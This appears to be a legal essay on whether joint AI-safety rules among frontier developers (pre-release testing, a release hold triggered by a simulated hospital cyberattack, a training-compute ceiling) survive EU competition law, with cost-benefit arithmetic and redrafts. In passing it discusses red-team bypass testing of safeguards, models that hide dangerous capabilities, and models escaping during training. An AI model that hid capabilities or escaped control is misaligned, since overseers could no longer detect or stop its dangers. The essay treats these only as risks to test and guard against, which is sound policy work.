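On 30 November 2023, the FA Rule K arbitral tribunal rejected the agents' argument that the public-interest exception can never cover restrictions by object. Three weeks later the Court of Justice held that it cannot cover them, and Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Changing the law without admitting it* (2024) accordingly describes the older approach as "no longer good law". The older approach may survive in the UK. If it does, Rule C, the joint limit on the size of training runs, could still qualify for the exception there, but not under EU law.

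That route is unreliable for developers. The award binds only the parties to it, as Slaughter and May notes, and a UK court could adopt the newer EU position because section 60A lists later EU case law among the reasons for departure. The tribunal's reading of an older EU case is also unhelpful. In that case, French farmers' and slaughterhouses' organisations had agreed on minimum beef prices and a suspension of imports, and the EU's lower court considered *Wouters* irrelevant. The tribunal took this to mean that the organisations were not professional rule-making bodies, and a forum recently created by a few AI companies might not count as one either.

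Rule B, the release hold, has better prospects because it sets no prices and its aim is public safety. A UK court that followed the tribunal could ask whether the members reasonably considered the hold necessary, provided there was evidence to support that view, but it would not give the forum the discretion of a public authority. This test is slightly more generous than the one in *CD Tondela*, but FIFA still lost under it. The forum would need to prove that holding a model helps prevent an attack, and to explain why it chose its threshold.

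### A small chance of enormous harm

The cap on agents' fees involved frequent, modest harms. A release hold is harder to weigh because it imposes a regular cost on customers to prevent an attack that may never happen. Economists compare the two by multiplying the harm by the amount by which the rule reduces its probability. On this approach, the rule is worthwhile if:

**reduction in probability × harm > cost of the restriction**

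Suppose, for illustration, that a release hold delays five models a year by five weeks each, and that each week of delay to a model costs customers €200 million in lost choice and quality. The hold then costs customers €5 billion a year. If an attack would cause €1 trillion of harm, the hold breaks even when it cuts the annual probability of an attack by 0.5 percentage points. If an attack would cause €100 billion of harm, the hold has to cut that probability by 5 percentage points to break even.

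These reductions mean little without the starting risk, because a rule cannot remove more risk than exists.

| Harm from an attack | Reduction needed to break even | If the annual risk starts at 1% | If the annual risk starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 billion | 5 percentage points | Impossible | The hold must remove half the risk |
| €1 trillion | 0.5 percentage points | The hold must remove half the risk | The hold must remove one-twentieth |
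| €10 trillion | 0.05 percentage points | The hold must remove one-twentieth | The hold must remove one two-hundredth |

The same €5 billion hold can therefore be well worth its cost or impossible to justify, depending on the row and column. The developers would have to prove which row and column are correct, and nobody can do that at present.

Waiting to see whether an attack occurs is not a practical way to estimate the probability. If the annual risk is 1%, the chance of twenty years without an attack is about 82%. If the hold halves the risk to 0.5%, that chance rises to about 90%. Twenty years without an attack would therefore be very weak evidence that the hold worked. Capability tests and laboratory trials produce results sooner, but converting those results into an annual probability requires estimates of how many people would attempt an attack and how many would obtain the materials.

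The hold may also increase some risks. If it cuts the risk from members' models by 0.8 percentage points but drives customers to a careless competitor whose models add 0.4 points, the net reduction is 0.4 points. That is below the break-even point even for an attack causing €1 trillion of harm. If the EU's antitrust chief is right that competition makes AI safer, the benefit would be smaller still.

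The size of the harm is just as debatable, since a court would have to put a monetary value on human lives. If it valued each death at €3 million, €1 trillion of harm would correspond to about 330,000 deaths. The court would also have to decide whether to count deaths outside the EU, and whether to include economic losses that a later recovery might make up.

### Why unlimited harm breaks the calculation

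Some people who worry about AI consider human extinction an unlimited harm, because it would also prevent every future life. On that view, even a tiny reduction in its probability would outweigh any loss of competition. This reasoning would justify Rule C, a permanent ban on new models, or even a price cartel whose members promised to spend a little of the profit on safety. A court cannot use it to weigh safety against competition, because it would justify every restriction.

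Opponents could also use the formula to argue that a delay slightly raises the chance that a reckless government builds the first superintelligent system, or that people fail to develop a defence against some other threat to humanity. If extinction counts as unlimited harm, each side can claim an unlimited benefit, and the formula no longer produces an answer.

A very large finite figure causes almost the same problem. If extinction counts as €1,000 trillion of harm, the €5 billion hold breaks even when it reduces the probability of extinction by one in 200,000. No evaluator could distinguish such a small effect from none, so the result would depend almost entirely on the figure chosen for the harm.

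The strongest reply is that extinction would be incomparably bad, and a legal test that ignores its scale will sometimes give the wrong answer. This criticism is fair against any test that treats all serious harms alike. But the scale of a harm does not show that a particular agreement prevents it, and companies that benefit from an agreement have a strong incentive to overestimate both the harm and the agreement's ability to prevent it.

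### What courts use instead

EU courts deal with this problem partly by refusing to weigh purely hypothetical risks, as in the cases on antibiotics and fortified foods. An argument from unlimited harm therefore cannot rest on a mere possibility. However, this approach can also exclude a real danger that nobody has yet documented, which is a serious drawback when the danger is irreversible.

Once courts accept that a risk is real, they compare interests without converting them all into money. In *Pfizer*, the Court of First Instance described cost-benefit analysis as a form of proportionality in risk management, but it did not require the Council to calculate a break-even point. It held that public health takes precedence over economic considerations and can justify even substantial losses for some businesses. It also considered what farmers would lose, noting that they could raise animals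 without the antibiotics at issue, even if that cost more.

A developer could make a similar argument for a short release hold, since customers can keep using existing models while they wait. However, a court may give less weight to a private forum's decision about how much customers should sacrifice for safety. The priority of health also concerns the kind of interest at stake, so the court would still need to examine how much the rule restricts competition.

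Courts can assess how much a rule restricts competition far more reliably than they can assess the annual probability of a catastrophe. They can check whether a hold ends when a developer fixes its safeguards, whether members still compete on price, and whether smaller companies can meet the conditions. Courts will probably decide more cases on these features than on any estimate of expected harm. The more competition a rule removes, the more likely a court is to want strong evidence that the danger is serious and that the rule reduces it.

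The break-even calculation still helps to check the developers' reasoning. If they assume a 1% annual risk and €1 trillion of harm, their hold, which costs €5 billion a year, must remove half the risk to break even. If trials of the evaluator's methods suggest that it would remove only a third, its expected benefit is about €3.3 billion a year, which is less than its cost on the developers' own assumptions. Cutting the average delay from five weeks to three would reduce the cost to €3 billion, less than the expected benefit, provided that the evaluator can do the same work in the shorter time.

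## Taking three model rules through the whole test

Before applying the test to a long agreement, a court has to decide which clauses to judge together. That decision can determine whether a good safety rule survives, because developers may adopt it alongside a bad one.

### Which clauses a court judges together

Under paragraphs 66–70 of *ROGON*, each set of clauses with a distinct objective or effect needs its own proportionality review, unless splitting the clauses would be artificial. The Court of Justice of the European Union added that the closeness of a clause's link to the association's main purpose is not decisive. Members therefore cannot protect a clause just by pointing out that the forum exists to promote safety.

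Two clauses with the same aim may need separate justifications if their effects differ. Suppose a clause in Rule B, the release hold, named one company as the only evaluator. It would serve the same aim as the hold but restrict competition in testing, so the members would have to justify it separately.

Rule A's duties to give access, submit to testing and publish the results form one set. A release hold does not work without its threshold, its evaluator and its conditions on internal use, so they belong in the same set. But a hold against cyberattacks and a hold against biological attacks have different aims and evidence, so they are two sets.

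Suppose the members adopt Rules A, B and C in a single charter and state in the preamble that each commitment depends on the others. They might do this in good faith, to stop anyone from accepting only the easy duties. But a claimant could argue that the rules are therefore inseparable. If Rule C, the ceiling on training runs, restricts competition by object, Rules A and B could lose the public-interest exception along with it.

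Rule C could weaken the case for the other rules even if the court severs it from the charter. Article 101(2) TFEU makes only the unlawful clauses void if the others can stand without them, and national contract law determines what happens to the rest. But minutes recording that the members want "a year of slower progress" may refer only to the ceiling, and a claimant would still quote them as evidence of the release hold's purpose. The members should therefore adopt three agreements, each with its own objective, evidence and minutes, and let developers join one without the others.

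### Three drafts

In each draft, the members are competing frontier developers in a private forum that any developer can join on equal terms. The numbers are illustrative, and each draft contains a serious mistake.

> Rule A requires each member to give an approved independent evaluator access to any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, for up to four weeks, before releasing it. The evaluator sends its full report, including test records and the planned release date, to all members and publishes a summary. Each member decides alone whether and when to release its model. The rule lasts two years, and a member may leave on three months' notice.

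> **Rule B.** If a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can complete the forum's simulated attack on a hospital network at least half the time, its developer does not release it in any country until an approved evaluator is satisfied that it is safe. Until then, the developer runs it only in an isolated, monitored environment. The threshold lapses after six months unless the members renew it. A member may leave on three months' notice but must complete any hold that has already begun.

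> Rule C bars members for twelve months from starting any training run of more than 10^27 FLOP. An auditor inspects each member's computing records every month. The ceiling applies regardless of a member's safeguards, and no member may leave before the twelve months end.

This version of Rule B covers only cyberattacks. A biological hold would need its own text.

| Step | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
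|---|---|---|---|
| Object gate | At risk, because rivals learn each other's plans | Probably passes if developers can end their own holds | Probably fails |
| Objective | Finding dangers to the public before release | Keeping hospital care available | None stated |
| Evidence | Good for cyber risk | Good for cyber risk, incomplete for a biological version | Weak for lasting loss of control |
| Suitability | Good if the evaluator has full access | Good while outsiders lag behind | Doubtful |
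| Milder measures | Testing by each developer alone | Rule A and a revised Code of Practice | Rule B, or conditions on large runs |
| Threshold and procedure | Few problems, since nobody blocks a release | "Safe" is too vague, and the evaluator has no deadline | The compute threshold is itself the restriction |
| Balance | Small loss of competition | Depends on the length of the delay | Members stop competing on the size of training runs for a year |
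| Result as drafted | Could fail | Probably fails | Almost certainly fails |
| Result after redrafting | Should pass | Has a reasonable chance | Remains doubtful |

### Rule A: who sees the results

Rule A leaves members free to release what they like, but it could fail the test before anyone considers safety, because every member would learn when its rivals plan to launch and how good their models are. Passing this information through an evaluator does not help, since Article 101 TFEU also covers exchanges through a third party.

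Technical documents can reveal a company's commercial plans. European Law Blog's *Collective compliance at the expense of competitive uncertainty?* explains that a risk assessment may show where a company feels vulnerable and intends to invest. Safety protocols give clues to its costs, and implementation plans can disclose the timing of a release. In *Banco BPN* (2024), a case about information exchanged by Portuguese banks, the Court of Justice accepted that an exchange can be a restriction by object even if the companies agree on nothing else.

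Members might reply that the AI Act makes them document the same things. According to European Law Blog, the Court held in *Banco BPN* that an exchange required by law does not infringe Article 101 TFEU if it influences the market no more than compliance already does. But developers give their documentation on a model's risks mainly to the AI Office, so circulating it among competitors goes well beyond what the Act requires.

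The evaluator should therefore see more than the draft allows, and the other members much less:

> The evaluator may inspect the model, its test records and the relevant training records, and may question staff. Only the developer receives the full report. The evaluator publishes its findings when the developer releases the model, leaving out details that would help an attacker. It may warn other members earlier about a flaw that could affect their models, if the flaw concerns cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. It never passes on prices, costs, customers or release dates.

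The list of permitted warnings resembles one in a US bill. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, relaying Bloomberg, describes a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff for a narrow antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. The bill could not change EU law, but a short list like this is easier to defend than a general permission to share "safety information".

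Asianet Newsable also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks, and that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, thought they needed no waiver. He may be right, as long as the companies discuss threats and do not share their launch plans.

The redraft should get Rule A past the gate. A claimant could still argue that each developer can arrange outside testing on its own. The members' best reply is an example from the UK, where testing by the government's AI Security Institute is voluntary. According to Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure*, Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, the first time a major model had not been submitted. One case does not establish a pattern, but it shows that a developer can stop taking part in voluntary testing.

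The published findings should also explain the judgements behind them. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these decisions. The article proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing them. Rule A could adopt this idea with little harm to competition, because members could still make different choices and customers could compare them.

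### Rule B: when a hold ends

Under the draft of Rule B, a hold ends when the evaluator is satisfied that the model is "safe". This standard is as vague as the football approval rules in *Superleague*, and it undermines the members' best argument at the threshold stage, which is that each developer can end its own hold.

> The evaluator makes 3,000 varied attempts to bypass the safeguards and obtain the model's help with the attack. It clears the model if 20 or fewer succeed. It decides within four weeks of receiving the model and its safeguards. If it misses the deadline, the developer may choose another approved evaluator, which has two weeks to decide. The evaluator reviews the hold immediately if an outsider releases a comparable model without safeguards.

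The figures assume a target of fewer than 1% of attempts succeeding. A simpler test would make 300 attempts and require the safeguards to block every one. If the attempts are independent, passing that test gives about 95% confidence that the true success rate is below 1%. But safeguards with a true rate of 0.5%, well within the target, would fail it about 78% of the time. They would fail the longer test only about 8% of the time, and that test gives at least the same confidence. Since software can make most of the attempts, a court would probably expect the forum to use the longer test.

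A 1% target is reasonable only if the developer also blocks people who keep trying. Otherwise, someone who makes a hundred independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The evaluator should check this protection too.

The trigger for testing also needs revision. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the AI Act's compute threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. If forty models a year each occupied an evaluation team for four weeks, the forum would need 160 team-weeks, or more than three teams working all year. With fewer teams, small developers would have to queue to test models that nobody considers dangerous. A short screening test could clear most models in a day or two, leaving the full test for those whose screening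 results came anywhere near the threshold.

An evaluator that depends on the members for income may still look too close to them. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier labs, as Martino Lena mentions. If the EU did this, the forum could ask those teams to verify safeguards, which would remove most doubts about independence. The hold would still be a private agreement unless a public authority also had the power to decide on releases.

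Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act already covers the internal use that Rule B restricts. Huijts thinks it generally does not. He also thinks the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, offers limited help because it covers regulated services and often does not cover a company's internal systems. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the AI Act may still cover models a company never releases publicly.

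Rule B's conditions on internal use fill a gap if Huijts is right, but if Andrš is right, the AI Office may be able to impose similar conditions itself, which makes private ones harder to justify. Members can prepare for both possibilities by making their own conditions expire once the AI Office enforces equivalent ones.

With these changes, the cyber hold has a reasonable chance of passing the test. The biological hold is less likely to pass because the evidence for it is weaker. For both, the hardest objection to answer would still be that the developers should have asked the AI Office to put prior verification into the Code of Practice.

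### Rule C: from a ceiling to a condition

If a court finds that Rule C restricts competition by object, the public-interest exception is unavailable. The ceiling is then void, so members could not enforce it against a member that trained a larger model. The Commission could also fine each member up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and private claims can far exceed the fine (Hua and Belfield, 2021, *AI & Antitrust*).

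Some American lawyers would dispute that a slowdown is a cartel. According to the French technology site Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements preventing catastrophic risk increase output and promote competition, and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them. EU law has a similar doctrine, which allows a restriction that a lawful joint project cannot do without. But Rule C is not part of a larger project, because the ceiling is the whole agreement.

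John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told the companies something more useful. In his view, according to Clubic, they could have emphasised joint safety protocols and treated slower releases as a consequence. Holland & Knight similarly contrasts a promise to slow development together with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. Under EU law, however, new wording alone would achieve little, because courts judge what an agreement does. The developers would have to change the obligation:

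> A member may start a training run of more than 10^27 FLOP once an approved evaluator has verified that the model will run in isolation, that staff can stop it at any time, and that tests during training can detect a stated list of dangerous capabilities. The member may start as soon as it meets these conditions, whatever the other members do.

A developer with good safeguards could now train as large a model as it wanted. The members would no longer be agreeing on how far their engineering may go, so they could plausibly argue that the rule restricts competition only by effect. A court might still disagree, because the rule affects research as well as sales, and Article 101(1)(b) TFEU also protects "technical development". The redraft also needs a stated objective, such as preventing a model from escaping during training and disrupting essential services.

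Even if the original ceiling got past the gate, it would probably fail later, because the conditional version is an obvious milder alternative and the evidence for a lasting loss of control is weak. Suitability is doubtful too, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a run at the ceiling at the end of a year would match one that used nearly three times as much computation at the start. Their plausible range for the halving time, roughly 5 to 14 months, gives a multiple between 1.8 and 5.3.

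The redraft's compute trigger would still become outdated, and its tests might miss capabilities that a model hides. But a court could at least connect each condition to a danger.

### The exemption in Article 101(3) TFEU

A rule that fails the public-interest exception may still qualify for the Treaty's own exemption, which is open even to restrictions by object. The members would have to prove four things:

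1. The rule improves the production or distribution of goods, or promotes technical or economic progress. Courts apply this condition to services too.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the resulting benefit.
3. Each restriction is indispensable to obtaining that benefit.
4. The rule does not allow the members to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

The most encouraging precedent is the Commission's *CECED* decision, published in 2000. It exempted an agreement by almost all of Europe's washing machine manufacturers to stop making and importing their least energy-efficient models. Like Rule B, the agreement kept certain products off the market for the public good. The Commission found that buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills. It also estimated that the benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost of the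 machines.

An avoided catastrophe is much harder to measure than a saving on electricity. In *GlaxoSmithKline* (2009), the Court of Justice held that a future benefit need not be certain, and it accepted a test of whether the benefit was more likely than not to arise. Whether an AI safety rule passes this test depends largely on how the members define the benefit. If they claim to have prevented an attack whose annual probability is 1%, they will lose, because there would probably have been no attack anyway. They can instead claim to have reduced the risk, and then they only have to show that the rule probably does so.

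It seems right to count reduced risk as a benefit, since people pay for smoke alarms without expecting a fire. Lawrence's argument about output fits better here than at the gate, because an attack that shut down hospitals and power stations would reduce production across the economy.

The requirement that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits is harder to meet, because "consumers" means the direct and indirect customers for the affected products, not the public in general. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on sustainability agreements accept benefits to society only if the people who benefit overlap substantially with those customers and the customers' own share makes up for their loss.

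The shortened release hold from the earlier calculation costs customers €3 billion a year and reduces expected harm by about €3.3 billion. If customers make up 60% of the people it protects, and everyone benefits equally, their share of the benefit is about €2 billion. Customers would need to make up about 90% of the protected population to break even. Under the public-interest exception, a court can consider the protection of everyone, so a hold that fails here could still pass under that exception.

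Rule B's members should still plead the exemption as a second defence, particularly in case a court treats the hold as a restriction by object. The exemption offers Rule C's members little help, because a ceiling cannot be indispensable if a conditional rule would bring the same benefit.

### Asking the Commission first

Until 2004, companies could ask the Commission to exempt an individual agreement. Constantin points out that the EU then abolished those exemptions. Companies now assess their own agreements and bear the risk of being wrong.

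They can, however, ask for a guidance letter. Under its notice, revised in 2022, the Commission may give informal guidance on a novel or unresolved question if clarification would also be useful to others. Companies can apply before carrying out their agreement if their plans are far enough advanced. In July 2025 the Commission issued such a letter on a plan by port terminal operators to jointly buy electric container-handling equipment.

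A letter does not bind any court, and the Commission can change its mind. But it will not normally fine companies that relied on the letter in good faith, so long as they gave it accurate information and the facts have not materially changed. The Commission can also act quickly in an emergency, as it did in April 2020 when it sent a comfort letter to Medicines for Europe, a trade association, about cooperation to prevent shortages of hospital medicines. Developers should expect harder questions about a release hold, because it delays supply and that cooperation increased it.

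It is unclear how the Commission would receive a request. Politis' *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση* reports that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in September that he knew of no contact from Anthropic about pacing and that the Commission would not hold such bilateral talks anyway. Yet Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, made her own appeal for pacing on 16 September. Mondaq adds that she promised to invite the main frontier labs to discuss how the EU could support their efforts.

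That invitation does not permit developers to restrict competition, because companies remain liable under Article 101 TFEU if a public authority merely encourages them to do so. Developers could use the meeting to ask for written guidance, and a forum would be better placed to ask than a single company. The request should include the full text of Rule B and a narrow question, since a general question about "pacing" would probably get a general answer. For example, it could ask whether a hold that each developer can end by itself restricts competition by object.

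The Commission has a stronger power under Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003. On its own initiative, it can decide that Article 101 TFEU does not apply to an agreement if the EU's public interest requires such a decision. Companies have no right to such a decision, and the Commission did not use the power in the regulation's first two decades. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) treats regulatory guidance and legislation as separate remedies. Guidance would probably not be enough for Rule C.

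### Acting under public authority

A forum's rule could also fall outside competition law if the forum acted as a public authority under paragraph 29 of *ROGON*. The forum would have to act in the public interest, using powers that a Member State expressly grants and effectively controls.

For an AI forum, this would mean a statute that names the forum, defines the danger and sets the criteria for a threshold. A minister or agency would need real power to reject or change each threshold, and enough technical staff to know when to do so. A letter from a minister saying the government has no objection would be far from enough. Under paragraph 30, a state must also not let the body deprive competition rules of their effect by inducing companies to collude voluntarily.

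National legislation would also be an awkward basis for a frontier AI rule. One country's law would normally cover only releases in that country. The EU adopted the AI Act partly to stop Member States from imposing their own restrictions on AI, so a state that authorised a release hold might infringe the Act or the rules on free movement.

An EU law would avoid both problems. If the EU legislature required a release hold or a training ceiling, developers that obeyed would not be making an agreement, so Article 101 TFEU would not apply to their compliance. The legislature would still have to respect proportionality, but courts would give it far more discretion than they would give a private forum. Legislation is the only convincing legal route for a ceiling like the original Rule C.

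The Code of Practice does not offer the same protection. According to European Law Blog, the EU increasingly expects companies to work out compliance together, while competition law remains an external limit on how they do it. Developers that sign the Code and then privately agree when to release their models would still be making an agreement under competition law.

### What has changed since Hua and Belfield

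Hua and Belfield considered AI cooperation under EU competition law in 2021, before most of the judgments that now govern it. Their long-term examples were more drastic than Rule C. The Assist Clause, from OpenAI's 2018 charter, commits a company to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building artificial general intelligence, and to help it instead. The Windfall Clause commits companies to share extremely large profits from AI. Their article also covers information exchange and common standards.

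Hua and Belfield's general conclusion was that carefully structuring an agreement should prevent serious competition problems, either by keeping it outside Article 101(1) TFEU or by satisfying Article 101(3). That still looks right for common standards and incident reports, which resemble Rule A. It is much less convincing for the Assist Clause, which, as they acknowledged, could require a company to effectively shut down. If rivals agreed on such a clause today, a court could well find a restriction by object. The public-interest exception has not covered those restrictions since December 2023, however serious the danger.

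The other changes make joint rules harder to defend in some respects and easier in others. *Banco BPN* has made careless information exchange riskier, and the 2026 judgments require a closer comparison with milder measures. But *CD Tondela* opened the exception to less formal coordination through an association, and *ROGON* confirmed that the exception can cover rules that affect outsiders. The AI Act, only a proposal when Hua and Belfield wrote, now supports developers' objective but also gives claimants a strong alternative to point to.

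In a later essay, Hua and a co-author asked whether competition law can remain effective as AI changes, considering factors such as the speed of development and the number of developers. Both factors could change the result for Rule B. If only two developers remained at the frontier, a hold on one would leave customers with a single supplier of the best models. If open-weight models caught up within weeks, the hold would delay products without denying much to an attacker.
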